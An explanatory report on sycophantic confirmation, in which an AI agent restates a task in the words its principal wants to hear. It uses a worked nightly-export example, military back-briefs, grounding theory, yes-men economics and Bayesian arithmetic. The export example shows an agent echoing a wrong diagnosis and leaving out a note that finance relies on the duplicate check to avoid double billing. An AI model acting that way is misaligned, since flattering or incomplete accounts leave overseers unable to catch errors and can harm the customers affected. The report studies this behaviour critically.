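# Sycophantic confirmation: when an AI agent restates a task as its principal wishes to hear it

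## What a restatement is meant to check, and how agreement spoils it

A restatement is an AI agent's account, before it acts, of what its principal has asked it to do and why. The principal is the person or organisation that sets the task and whose intent the agent should serve. People who give instructions know what they meant but not what the other party understood, and hearing the task back in different words is an easy way to find out. The check works only if the agent could say something the principal doesn't expect. Language models tend to agree with their users, and an agent with that tendency may repeat the principal's own words and leave out anything it has found that counts against the task.

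### Confirmation briefs and back-briefs

Military subordinates routinely restate their orders in two kinds of briefing. The May 2014 edition of the U.S. Army's manual FM 6-0 describes a confirmation brief as a briefing that subordinates give their commander immediately after receiving an order. They give a back-brief later, when they have had time to complete a plan, to explain how they intend to carry out the mission from start to finish.

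*Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations*, a chapter of an Army lessons-learned newsletter, lists three parts of a confirmation brief: the commander's intent as the subordinate understands it, the unit's own task and purpose, and how its mission relates to those of other units. Crissman (2022), a retired major general, explains the practice to business readers in *I Don’t Know What I’ve Said Until You Tell Me*. In the version published by Chief Executive, he allows each subordinate only a few minutes, typically in front of a map or terrain model, and has them add what success would look like from their unit's side.

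Usage varies more than the manual suggests. An older Army newsletter chapter, *Types of Rehearsals*, uses "backbrief" both for when subordinates repeat what the commander wanted and why, and for when they later explain how they will do it. In *8-23 Brief Purpose*, a Marine Corps University training page, the commander expects even the confirmation brief to expose gaps and discrepancies between plans. The two briefs differ more consistently in when they happen, and therefore in what the subordinate can know by then. A lieutenant can repeat an order right after hearing it, but may not find out until a day later that the bridge is down.

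Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Army Research Laboratory, describe both briefings as ways for commanders to keep control of an operation. They write that when subordinates restate the mission and the intent, "it shows they correctly understood the orders". That claim is too strong even for people, who can repeat a sentence without grasping it, and for an AI agent it is the assumption that most needs testing.

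### Agents, preference training and sycophancy

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a file system or a browser. If a user asks why a program is slow, a chatbot replies with text, while an agent can open the logs, edit the code and run the program again. An agent that misreads a task can therefore change files or send messages before anyone has checked its interpretation. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents around their users, accordingly includes the principle that an agent should clarify and confirm the user's goal, context and constraints whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome.

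Most of the models inside these agents have gone through preference training, which pushes a model towards responses that people prefer. In the standard version, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the original model so that its responses score well with the reward model. If these people sometimes prefer agreement to correction, the reward model's scores will reflect that preference too.

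Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour agreement with the user, or the user's approval, over accuracy or candour. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, surveyed 106 experts on the subject, and 88.7% agreed that preference learning is its primary cause. (That is a poll of informed opinion. The training experiments are a separate matter.)

Researchers use "sycophancy" for a wide range of behaviour. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with users' false claims, endorsing what they did in personal conflicts, supporting their political views, and failing to challenge how they frame a situation. Results depend on which meaning is used. Ye and colleagues point to one benchmark that ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested and another that ranks it as the least.

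The survey's distinction between overt and quiet agreement is useful for understanding restatements. Ye and colleagues also reviewed 70 papers, of which 44 dealt with overt factual agreement, where a model contradicts a correct answer to side with a user's error. Only 11 dealt with a model that carries on without correcting a flawed premise, and 16 with framing, hedging or omitted alternatives that favour the user's leaning (some papers count more than once). An agent that echoes a mistaken instruction is agreeing quietly, so much of the literature measures a related but different behaviour. The experts did not consider quiet agreement milder than overt agreement, at least where it concerns a user's views. On a scale from −3 to +3, they gave an average of 1.11 to a model that reflects the user's interpretation of a subjective matter without presenting other viewpoints, and 1.13 to overt agreement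 with users' positions generally.

Full-blown sycophancy is easiest to see in an assistant that has been told to be sycophantic. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) includes instructions for a "hard-sycophantic" assistant, for an experiment on how people rate such assistants. The assistant must agree with the user's beliefs even if it has doubts, must not challenge the user's assumptions, and must back down when the user objects, on the theory that the user knows better or has context the assistant lacks. Ordinary models get no such instructions and agree less consistently. But an agent taking orders from a manager could often defend backing down as good sense.

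### The nightly export

Suppose a company's nightly export of billing records to another system has become slow. The manager in charge tells a coding agent to speed it up by removing the duplicate check, which looks for records that appear twice. The manager believes this check is the bottleneck.

Before answering, the agent opens the logs and the repository (the folder that holds the project's code and notes). According to the logs, a run takes three hours, of which the duplicate check accounts for four minutes and the transfer over the network for well over two hours. In the repository there is a file in which an earlier maintainer wrote that the finance team relies on the check to avoid billing customers twice. The manager has asked the agent to restate the task before it changes anything. It might write this:

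> Understood. You want the nightly export to run faster. The duplicate check is the bottleneck, so I'll remove it and run the export to confirm it still completes. I'll leave the rest of the job as it is.

Or it might write this:

> As I understand it, you want the nightly export to finish sooner. Your request assumes that the duplicate check is slowing it down, but according to the logs, the check takes about four minutes of a three-hour run, and the network transfer takes most of the time. According to a note in the repository, finance relies on this check to avoid billing customers twice, though I don't know whether the note is still current. I propose leaving the check in place and working on the transfer first. If you still want the check removed, I'd skip it in this export only and leave the shared code alone, but someone should ask finance first. Shall I go ahead with the transfer?

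The first version is polite, clear and faithful to the request, except that it states the manager's belief about the bottleneck as fact. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026), a paper on technical diagnosis with language models, offers a better rule, which is to treat a user's unverified explanation as a possible cause to investigate and not as evidence for that cause. The longer version follows this rule by separating the goal, which the manager is entitled to set, from the diagnosis, which could prove wrong when checked against the logs.

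Programmers call the manager's mistake an XY problem, in which a person asks for help with an attempted solution, X, when the real need is Y. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a driver who wants a louder car stereo because the engine is making a terrifying rattle. The paper also explains that the problem takes a different form with agents than with models that only answer questions, because an agent can use its tools to check a suggestion and can correct itself even after going along with it at first. The agent in the export case had already done its checking, but none of it reached the manager.

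### Two jobs

The manager needs the restatement to show how the agent reads the task. "Remove the duplicate check" could mean skipping the check in this one export or deleting it from shared code that several other jobs use. The short restatement fits either reading, so a manager who approves it doesn't know which one they have approved.

The manager also needs to hear what the agent knows against the task. Here that means the logs and the note about finance.

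An agent can do either job and fail at the other. Suppose it had written that it would skip the check only in the nightly export and leave the shared code untouched. That would make clear exactly how it had read the task, but some customers might still be billed twice. Or it could warn at length about finance while planning to edit the wrong export.

People already use restatements to check both the subordinate's understanding and the superior's plan. The Army newsletter that lists the contents of a confirmation brief also tells commanders to use back-briefs to find problems in their own concept of operations as well as in their subordinates'. Bungay (2011), in *How to Make the Most of Your Company's Strategy*, says the same of companies. The people giving a back-brief check their understanding, and their superiors learn what the original direction implies and may revise it. In his invented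 example, a manager named Joe earns part of his bonus from the number of new products his group delivers. Joe could raise that number by finishing the easiest projects, which might do little for the business. His team works out other measures, and Bungay expects Joe's bosses to change the official ones after the back-brief. If Joe had only recited his targets, he would have shown that he understood them without giving his bosses any reason to change them.

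With human subordinates, objections come mostly in the back-brief, because someone who has just received an order has had little chance to find any. An agent can read a log file in seconds, so it seems fair for a principal to expect a single restatement both to show how the agent understood the task and to raise objections. But if the agent had to answer before opening any files, its silence about finance would not suggest a lack of candour.

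### Other ways for a restatement to fail

Sycophantic confirmation is a restatement that is shaped by what the principal seems to want to hear and that hides the agent's doubt about the task or its different reading of it. Ye and colleagues treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs and assume nothing about intent, which experimenters can seldom observe. This report does the same, so "hides" implies no motive. The definition does require that the agent had a doubt or a different reading, and that the principal's apparent wishes explain why the restatement omits it. Several other failures produce a bad restatement without meeting both conditions.

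Restating a task was designed to catch honest misunderstandings. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of how agents deal with users, gives the example of a request to "return the shirt I bought last week" when the user has recently bought several shirts. If the agent picks the wrong shirt and names it in its restatement, the user can easily see and correct the mistake. Repeating "the shirt you bought last week" would hide the mistake, even though it isn't flattery. Unclear limits on what an agent may do cause similar trouble. They weakened compliance in *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on underspecified tasks, and the agents seldom asked for clarification.

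An agent can also fail to notice the problem. If it had never opened the logs, or had opened them and missed the significance of the four minutes, it would have had no doubt to report. The remedy is a more thorough search, and asking the agent to be franker would help little.

The boundary is unclear in practice, because a confident diagnosis from the manager may be the reason the agent looked no further. One test is to give the same agent the same repository and ask only for a faster export. If its restatement now mentions the network and finance, and both disappear once the manager blames the duplicate check, the manager's framing caused the change. Framing here covers the assumptions, diagnosis and wording with which a user presents a task. Wu and colleagues made this type of comparison on finished tasks, adding a plausible but wrong suggestion to each, and found relative drops in performance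 of up to 46.7%. A lower score alone is not enough to tell whether an agent found the problem and kept quiet or stopped looking, so somebody has to examine what the agent opened and wrote along the way.

A candid restatement does not help a reviewer who does not read it, or who overlooks the agent's original error because they expect the agent to correct itself later, as some participants did in *When Should Users Check?* (2025).

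The manager who receives the short restatement knows none of this. They see only their own view of the export, fluently restated after the word "Understood". If the agent would have written the same thing whether the logs pointed to the duplicate check or the network, the restatement cannot help the manager tell which is true. It may still make the manager more confident. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a user who grows more confident from replies fitted to their own hypothesis but gets no closer to the truth. If an agent objects at least some of the time when it has grounds to, its agreement carries some information.

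## Theory: when a restatement counts as evidence of shared understanding

The likelihood ratio measures how much a principal can learn from an accepted restatement. It is the probability that the principal accepts the restatement if the agent has read the task correctly, divided by the probability that the principal accepts it if the agent has not. If the ratio is 1, acceptance is no evidence of whether the agent has read the task correctly.

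### What an acceptance is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose agents read a certain kind of task correctly 80% of the time, which is odds of 4:1. A candid agent states its reading, and the principal accepts the restatement with probability 0.95 if the reading is right (clumsy wording occasionally puts them off) and 0.20 if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given evidence, multiplies the odds by that ratio, raising them from 4:1 to 19:1. The principal's acceptance therefore raises the chance that the agent has understood from 80% to 95%.

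An echoing agent mostly returns the principal's own words, which look right to the principal whether or not the agent has read the task correctly. The principal therefore accepts with probability 0.97 if the reading is correct and 0.90 if it isn't. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.08, so acceptance raises the chance of a correct reading from 80% to about 81%.

| Out of 100 tasks, 20 of them misread | Candid agent | Echoing agent |
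| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct readings that the principal accepts | 76 of 80 | about 78 of 80 |
| Misreadings that the principal accepts | 4 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Chance of a correct reading after acceptance | 95% | 81% |
| Chance of a correct reading after rejection | 20% | 55% |

Principals approve the echoing agent's restatements in about 96 tasks out of 100 and the candid agent's in 80. Ranking agents by approval rate would favor the echoing agent, even though principals miss 18 of its misreadings and only 4 of the candid agent's.

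Asking again would help very little. It takes 21 acceptances of echoing restatements to provide as much evidence as one acceptance of a candid restatement, assuming the errors are independent, which is unlikely when the same model rereads the same request. The difference between the agents also grows as tasks become vaguer. If agents misread half the tasks of some kind, a candid agent whose restatement is accepted has an 83% chance of being right, compared with 52% for an echoing agent.

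Principals can't see any of these probabilities. A principal who mistakes an echoing agent for a candid one will be 95% sure of readings that are right 81% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to silence. Suppose the agent sees a serious problem in 20 tasks out of 100 and never raises a false alarm. If it hides 10% of the problems it sees, it stays silent in 82 tasks, two of which have a problem, so the chance of a problem when it is silent is about 2%. If it hides 60%, it stays silent in 92 tasks, 12 of which have a problem, and the chance is about 13%. (These hiding rates are also invented, but experiments on whole tasks have measured real ones.) The chance was 20% before the agent responded, so even the second agent's silence is some evidence that the task has no serious problem, though not much for a principal who is about to let it edit billing code.

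An agent is also silent about problems it never noticed. If 10 tasks out of 100 also have a serious problem that the agent overlooks, the chance of a serious problem when the agent raises none rises to about 15% for the more candid agent and about 24% for the other. Most of the candid agent's 15% comes from problems it overlooked.

### Repeating words and using them

What an agent puts in a restatement determines whether it can separate a right reading from a wrong one. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, studied the equivalent problem in ordinary conversation, using a large collection of recorded British conversations to work out how speakers establish that others have understood them. They argue that saying something does not by itself add it to the common ground, which is what both parties take to be understood between them. The listener also has to accept it by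 giving some evidence of having understood. The two continue until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes, a standard Clark and Schaefer call the grounding criterion. They expect people to want stronger evidence when more depends on whether the listener has understood.

They list five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest. A listener can keep paying attention, start on a relevant next turn, acknowledge with a nod or an "uh huh", demonstrate their understanding, for example with a paraphrase, or repeat the speaker's words verbatim. Ranking verbatim repetition highest is a difficulty for anyone who worries about agents that echo their principals.

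The ranking makes more sense for speech, where listeners often mishear. Clark and Schaefer distinguish hearing an utterance correctly from understanding what the speaker meant by it, and repeating the words is excellent proof of having heard them. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) explains that people have special techniques for content that has to survive word for word, such as telephone numbers, names and addresses. In calls to British directory enquiries, customers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. Understanding a telephone number requires little more than getting the digits right. An agent, however, receives its instructions as text, so repeating them proves only that it has the words, which nobody doubted.

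In *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*, Traum objects to the order of the top two kinds of evidence, even for human conversation. Traum argues that demonstration is usually stronger evidence than verbatim display because it shows some understanding as well as perception. For restatements, Traum's order is clearly better.

One of the recorded conversations illustrates why. A speaker asks who "evaluates" a property, and the other answers that the building society's surveyor would. The first speaker says no, and explains that the question was about who decides the asking price. The misunderstanding came out because the listener answered the question. If the listener had only repeated it, both would have gone on believing that they meant the same thing.

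People often check that they mean the same person or object by describing it differently. In an exchange that Clark and Brennan quote, one speaker mentions "that young gentleman from the park" and the other asks whether that means Joe Wright. This works as a check because the new description could have been wrong. An agent asked to return "the shirt I bought last week" could do the same by asking whether the user means the blue linen one that arrived on Tuesday.

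But different words alone are not enough. In the nightly export case, the agent could have promised to "eliminate the deduplication step", which shares almost no words with the manager's request but is just as ambiguous about whether other jobs would lose the check too. Language models produce synonyms easily, so a fluent paraphrase is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person. A restatement raises the likelihood ratio when it commits the agent to something that would be false on the other reading, such as "I'd skip it in this export only".

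Traum also objects to counting a relevant next turn as acceptance. Sometimes the next turn would have been just as relevant if the previous speaker had never spoken, and then it may show only obliviousness. The agent's offer to "run the export to confirm it still completes" is an example, since it would be sensible for any change to any export, whatever the logs contain.

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) warns that an AI model can perform grounding acts, the moves that build or check common ground, through repetition and persistent vocabulary without sharing a plan or goal with the person. In the benchmark, a person and an AI model solve a puzzle together, and the evidence of common ground is whether they manage to coordinate their actions. A principal who reads a restatement before the work starts does not yet have that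 evidence.

Clark and Brennan also caution against treating a lack of visible trouble as proof of understanding. They write that people who looked only for signs that they had been misunderstood would often accept information with little justification. An agent's silence about problems gives a principal only this weaker reassurance. A statement such as "I checked the logs, and the duplicate check takes most of the run time" would be positive evidence, and the principal could verify it.

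### Yes-men

Clark and his co-authors describe partners who are trying to make themselves understood. Their account doesn't cover a subordinate who understands fully but still slants the report. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models that case in economic terms. Its workers conform because of how the firm pays them, not because they are cowards or flatterers by nature. The firm pays them that way to get them to work hard.

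*Why Yes Men*, a post on Overcoming Bias, sets out the basic model. A boss needs to estimate some quantity, such as the best value for a design parameter. An employee can investigate to get a noisy signal of it, which becomes less noisy the harder the employee works. The boss also has a signal, but a worse one. The boss can't see how hard the employee works, and nobody will ever learn the true value.

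The boss still wants to reward effort but can only check the employee's report against the boss's own estimate, so pay depends on how close the two are. The employee's findings and the boss's estimate are both centred on the truth, so an employee who investigates carefully tends to land nearer that estimate than one who guesses. As long as the employee knows nothing about the boss's opinion, an honest report also earns the most.

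The problem arises when the employee can find out what the boss thinks. The best-paid report is then the employee's best prediction of the boss's estimate. The employee can base that prediction on the investigation, but also on remarks in meetings, which probably take less effort to gather.

A hypothetical case shows how strong the incentive to match someone else's belief can be. A manager wants to know how many extra sales an advertising campaign produced, which nobody can observe directly. An analyst's data point to 1,000, but the analyst gathers from various remarks that the manager believes it was about 7,000. The analyst's data have an error variance (average squared error) of 1 unit, the manager's own estimate has one of 4, and the analyst's impression of that estimate adds another 1. The errors are independent and normally distributed, and nothing else is known about the campaign.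 The analyst's pay falls as the squared difference between the report and the manager's estimate grows.

The manager's opinion contains information, so an analyst who wants to get the campaign right would give it the correct weight of one sixth and estimate 2,000. An analyst who wants to be paid would give it five sixths and report 6,000.

The manager sees that 6,000 is close to 7,000 and takes it as support. Even a manager who knew how the analyst was shading the figure could recover little of what the data showed, because the manager doesn't know exactly what impression the analyst had formed. An honest report would have cut the error variance of the manager's own estimate from 4 to 0.8. The shaded report, corrected as well as possible, cuts it only to about 3.5. Although the analyst did all the work, five sixths of the benefit of hiring one is lost.

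Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that workers stay honest, and that the wish to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralised. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) dispute that firms must choose between incentive pay and honesty. They show in *“Yes Men,” Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a suitably designed contract can get the worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. If they are right, conformity comes from badly designed pay and firms could in principle avoid it.

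Some conformity isn't a distortion. Kim and Ryu point out in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that an instruction carries information, which a subordinate can't ignore even when their own evidence contradicts it. The manager of the nightly export may know something about the duplicate check that isn't in the logs, so an agent that becomes less sure of its own diagnosis after hearing the manager's may be reasoning well. It should still include the four minutes in its restatement, because the manager can weigh the two sources only if they have both.

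### How far preference training resembles the model

Preference training has a similar structure, with the people who compare responses (the labellers) in the boss's place. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out the common version of the reward model, in which the probability that a labeller prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, and approaches 100% for the higher-scoring response as the difference grows. The scores therefore reflect what labellers choose, and accuracy affects the scores only by affecting those choices, just as the truth affects the employee's pay only through the boss's opinion.

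Suppose (the number is invented) that labellers choose the response that agrees with the user 60% of the time when two responses are otherwise alike. A reward model that fits their choices will score agreement about 0.4 higher, the natural logarithm of 60/40, and training will then favour agreement throughout. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined whether labellers do have such a preference, using 15,000 pairs of responses. The user's opinion is often in the prompt, so it is more readily available to the model than a manager's opinion is to the employee.

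The analogy is weaker where somebody can check the outcome. The economic model depends on nobody ever learning the true value, but much of what coding agents do can be tested. A developer can measure whether the export runs faster after the change and reward the model for that, whatever a labeller thinks. An agent trained this way has a reason to find the real bottleneck but less reason to mention it beforehand, because a test of the finished export doesn't score the restatement unless someone builds a test for that too. So a model could become very good at diagnosis and still report what its principal wants to hear.

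The people who rate responses are also usually not the principal. In the economic model, the boss judges reports against their own opinion. A labeller who compares two replies to a stranger's question about exports has no attachment to the stranger's diagnosis and may well prefer the reply that corrects it, which should weaken the pull towards agreement. But the labeller probably hasn't read the logs either, which makes it hard to tell whether a restatement omits a problem or there was no problem to report. Training on users' own ratings is closer to the economic model, because these users are scoring replies to their own opinions.

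The causes of the behaviour also differ. The employee works out what the boss wants and decides to supply it, whereas training can make a model agree more often without any such calculation. The firm created the incentive because the employee would slack off without it, but a model doesn't need to be paid to work. Prendergast's argument that firms can't easily do without this pay therefore doesn't show that developers must accept sycophancy.

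The Overcoming Bias post objects that the economic model gets real bosses wrong. In the model, a boss should hide their opinion until the last possible moment, because revealing it destroys the incentive to investigate. Real bosses of yes-men tend to make their views plain. The post suggests that they may want to display dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by how well their subordinates agree with them. People who use agents have a more innocent reason for revealing their views. They can't delegate a task without saying what they want, and they naturally add what they think is wrong. The manager of the export had to reveal the goal, but could have kept quiet about the duplicate check.

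### More confident and no better informed

A principal who knows that an agent is echoing them can discount what it writes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University, examines a user who doesn't know. This user goes wrong despite reasoning without error and having no bias towards confirmation.

The user has seen some initial data, d₀, and believes each possible hypothesis h to the degree p(h | d₀). They pick one hypothesis, h\*, with a probability equal to their belief in it, and tell the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores h\* and replies with data from the real world. The user updates by Bayes' rule, and over many rounds their beliefs converge on the truth, if the truth is among the hypotheses they considered. A sycophantic chatbot draws its reply, d₁, from p(d | h\*), the distribution of data expected if h\*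 were true, but the user treats d₁ as new evidence about the world.

Batista and Griffiths then ask what such users believe on average after seeing a reply. The probability that a user sees a particular reply d₁ is the sum, over all the hypotheses they might have named, of p(d₁ | h\*) times p(h\* | d₀). Bayes' rule divides by the same sum, because it is also the probability the user assigned to d₁. The two sums cancel, leaving p(d₁ | h) times p(h | d₀). Adding this up over every possible reply gives p(h | d₀), the belief the user started with. The truth doesn't appear in the calculation, so it can't affect the result.

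The numbers in this example are also invented. A hundred managers each think it 60% likely that the duplicate check is slowing their export and 40% likely that the network is. Sixty tell the agent it's the check, and 40 tell it it's the network. The agent replies with one piece of evidence, which has an 80% chance of pointing to the true cause if the agent is unbiased, or to the cause the manager named if it is sycophantic. A manager who receives evidence for the check becomes 86% confident in it, while one who receives evidence for the network drops to 27%. With the sycophantic agent, 56 managers receive evidence for the check and 44 for the network, so their average confidence in the check stays at 60%. If the network is to blame and the agent is unbiased, the average falls to 39%.

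Every manager has changed their mind to some degree, but as a group they have learned nothing. An individual who keeps returning with the same hypothesis h\* does worse, because each reply is sampled from p(d | h\*) and their confidence in h\* keeps rising.

The cancellation is exact only if users name hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. Real managers probably name whichever cause they think most likely. If all hundred had blamed the check, the sycophantic agent would have raised their average confidence in it from 60% to 74%, again without any evidence from the world. The paper's assumption therefore understates the agent's effect on average confidence in this case.

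To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online for a version of a classic psychology task. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people first guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 their hypothesis, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another sequence that fitted the rule.

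The researchers varied how the chatbot chose these sequences. With random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 8.4% when the sequences fit the participant's hypothesis and 5.9% with GPT-5.1's default behaviour. Participants' confidence fell by an average of 56.8 points with the random sequences, but rose by 9.5 with the confirming sequences and 5.4 with the default chatbot.

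When sequences were chosen to contradict participants' hypotheses, 14.1% of participants discovered the rule, about half as many as with random sequences, and confidence fell by 20.6 points. The difference in discovery rates between contradicting and confirming sequences was small enough to be due to chance. On these figures, an agent that objects on principle would be a poor substitute for one that reports whatever it finds.

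The comparison between the default chatbot and the random sequences is the most convincing result. The paper's claim that the default chatbot was equivalent to the deliberately confirming one is less convincing for discovery, because the researchers counted any difference within about 12 percentage points as equivalent and both rates were below 9%. More participants also dropped out before the final confidence rating with random sequences (16.1%) than with confirming ones (1.8%), which could have distorted the comparison between these groups, though hardly by 60 points.

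The chatbot produced these effects without deceiving anyone. In the confirming condition, its instructions were to choose sequences that fitted both the real rule and the participant's guess, and this selection caused the harm. An agent can do the same to a principal by filling a restatement with true statements that suit the request and leaving out the note about finance.

Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that their task is abstract and low-stakes, and that matching what the user already has in mind is often correct in creative work. An agent restating a task should also match the manager's view of the goal, since only the manager can say what the manager wants. Their analysis applies to the diagnosis that came with the goal.

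## Human practice: what restating an order catches and misses

Researchers have measured some of the effects of having people restate orders to one another. The military evidence is closest to an AI agent's situation, but there isn't much of it. Air traffic control and medicine offer far more data on simpler kinds of restatement.

### Four battalions

Lawrence Shattuck's study of four US Army battalions, published in 2000, tested whether company commanders would act as their battalion commander intended when events departed from the plan. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to turn it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then spent a week writing their own orders. They knew only that the exercise was practice in developing orders.

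An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their assigned mission but could still achieve what the battalion commander ultimately wanted. In the other, they had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders described the response they expected from each company commander, and the company commanders gave their own answers. The battalion commanders then compared those answers with the responses they had expected.

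The 16 company commanders had two reports each, which made 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in 17 of them, or 53%. In three of those 17, the company commander had misread the available information and reached the expected decision by coincidence. In three others, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Not counting these six as matches leaves 11 of the 32 episodes, or 34%.

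The company commanders briefed their orders to the battalion commander before they saw the situation reports, so every mismatch came after something close to a back-brief. We can't tell whether the briefings helped, because all 16 company commanders gave one and there is no group without briefings for comparison. Shattuck also doesn't report what anyone said in them. The sample is small, and two answers from the same person aren't independent. Even if all 32 episodes were independent, 17 matches would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 69%.

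The study does show that a subordinate can brief a plan back and still depart from the commander's intent when the plan stops fitting the situation. Some of the causes would have been hard to detect in a briefing. In some cases the two commanders understood a doctrinal term such as "delay" differently, so a company commander who promised to delay the enemy could have sounded right to both. A few company commanders stuck to their assigned mission, which they could have restated perfectly, although a nearby event had put the larger goal at risk.

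Shattuck recommends giving commanders and subordinates invented situation reports and comparing their reasoning. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tried a similar exercise with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Leaders asked "what if" questions about a scenario and discussed the answers for 45 to 75 minutes. Afterwards, subordinates' answers to a questionnaire were closer to their leader's than before, and 70% of participants reported learning something about the leader's intent. The study had no control group, and some teams and their leaders were chosen at random, so almost any hour of conversation might have helped. The "what if" questions still seem well chosen. The manager in the export case could have asked what the agent would do if the export stayed slow without the duplicate check, and the obvious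 answer would have involved the network.

### Repeating the words: air traffic control

When a controller tells a pilot to change altitude, heading or radio frequency, the pilot repeats the instruction. Controllers call this a readback and are supposed to listen for mistakes and correct them. A readback mainly tests whether the pilot heard the instruction correctly.

In *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017) coded ten hours of routine radio traffic from the Kansas City control centre. Controllers issued 1,169 clearances and instructions, and pilots read back nine of them wrongly, a rate of 0.77%. Eight of the nine errors were in radio frequencies. Controllers corrected seven of the nine and missed two. A 1993 study of the same type of airspace had found an error rate of 0.76%.

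Other researchers have reported much higher rates, partly because they count differently. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) applied a stricter coding scheme to 51 hours of recordings and found substituted or transposed items in 4% of pilots' responses and omissions in 67%. Estimates of how many errors controllers miss vary even more. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) reviews tower studies in which controllers left 40% of errors uncorrected, and a later study of the airspace around airports in which they left 92% uncorrected.

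Pilots don't have to repeat a controller's instruction word for word. *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, by Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues, gives an example in which almost every phrase differs ("two zero zero zero" becomes "two thousand") but the meaning is the same. In their recordings of Icelandic air traffic, missing readbacks were more common than wrong ones. They found problems in 87 of about 2,200 exchanges, and in 51% of those 87 the pilot had failed to read back some or all of the instruction.

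A pilot can read back an instruction correctly and still repeat the controller's mistake. Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998), in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, analysed 386 incident reports, most of them from pilots. In 73, the controller failed to notice either their own wrong instruction in the readback or a problem with what the pilot said they intended to do. One controller meant to assign a heading of 050 degrees but said 200. The pilot correctly repeated 200, and the controller missed the mistake. These "hearback type II" errors, as Cardosi and colleagues call them, made up 18% of the errors in the reports. This figure doesn't measure their share of errors in ordinary radio traffic, because people seldom report a slip that somebody corrected at once.

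The short restatement in the export case failed in the same way, because it accurately repeated the manager's mistaken diagnosis. But the pilot probably could not have known that the controller meant 050, whereas the agent had read the logs.

Repeated numbers can also conceal a misunderstanding. Another controller in the incident reports told a pilot to fly a heading of 270, and the pilot answered, "OK, leaving 310 for 270". The controller took both numbers for headings, but the pilot meant altitudes and descended too close to another aircraft. If the pilot had said "descending", the controller could have caught the error.

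Readbacks are also just one of several checks, since controllers keep watching where the aircraft goes. Chen and colleagues estimate that US airports with control towers have one runway incursion (an aircraft on a runway without permission) for every 163,000 readback errors that controllers fail to correct. A principal who approves a restatement and comes back an hour later gives up most of the protection those other checks provide.

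### Explaining in one's own words: teach-back

In teach-back, a doctor or nurse explains something and asks the patient to explain it back in their own words. If the patient has misunderstood, the clinician explains again and checks again. For a practical skill, such as measuring out a dose of medicine, the patient may demonstrate it instead.

Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. The most consistent benefit was that parents and other carers gave children's medicines more accurately and safely. The reviewers rated the evidence for this as moderate certainty, and the evidence that carers knew more about the medicines as low certainty. For most other outcomes, including asthma control and carers' confidence, the certainty was low or very low and the results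 varied more.

These trials can't isolate the effect of restating. Many combined teach-back with other help, such as pictograms, plain language or a standard dosing syringe, and any of these could reduce dosing errors without the parent explaining anything. Şenol and colleagues judged none of the main results to have a low risk of bias. They included only trials whose comparison group had no teach-back or equivalent check, so the review can't show whether explaining in one's own words works better than repeating. Testing that would take a trial in which one group repeats the instructions and the other explains them.

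People can also easily believe they are using teach-back when they aren't. The review *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes a 2019 study in which medical residents thought they used it 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time. After training, they used it 53% of the time.

Teach-back probably misses the same kind of error as the readback. A parent who heard "fifteen" millilitres instead of "five" will reveal the mistake when they explain the dose back to the doctor. But if the doctor prescribed fifteen by mistake, few parents will know enough about the drug to object. The parent may explain the wrong dose just as fluently, and the doctor will be satisfied that the parent has understood.

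### Subordinates who keep quiet

Some subordinates know enough to object but say nothing, which organisational researchers call employee silence. *Reading the Wind*, a paper on how leaders' negative emotions affect employee silence, distinguishes it from merely offering few opinions, because a silent employee has a concern and consciously withholds it. An agent does something close to this when it finds the note about finance and leaves it out, though "consciously" may not apply to the agent.

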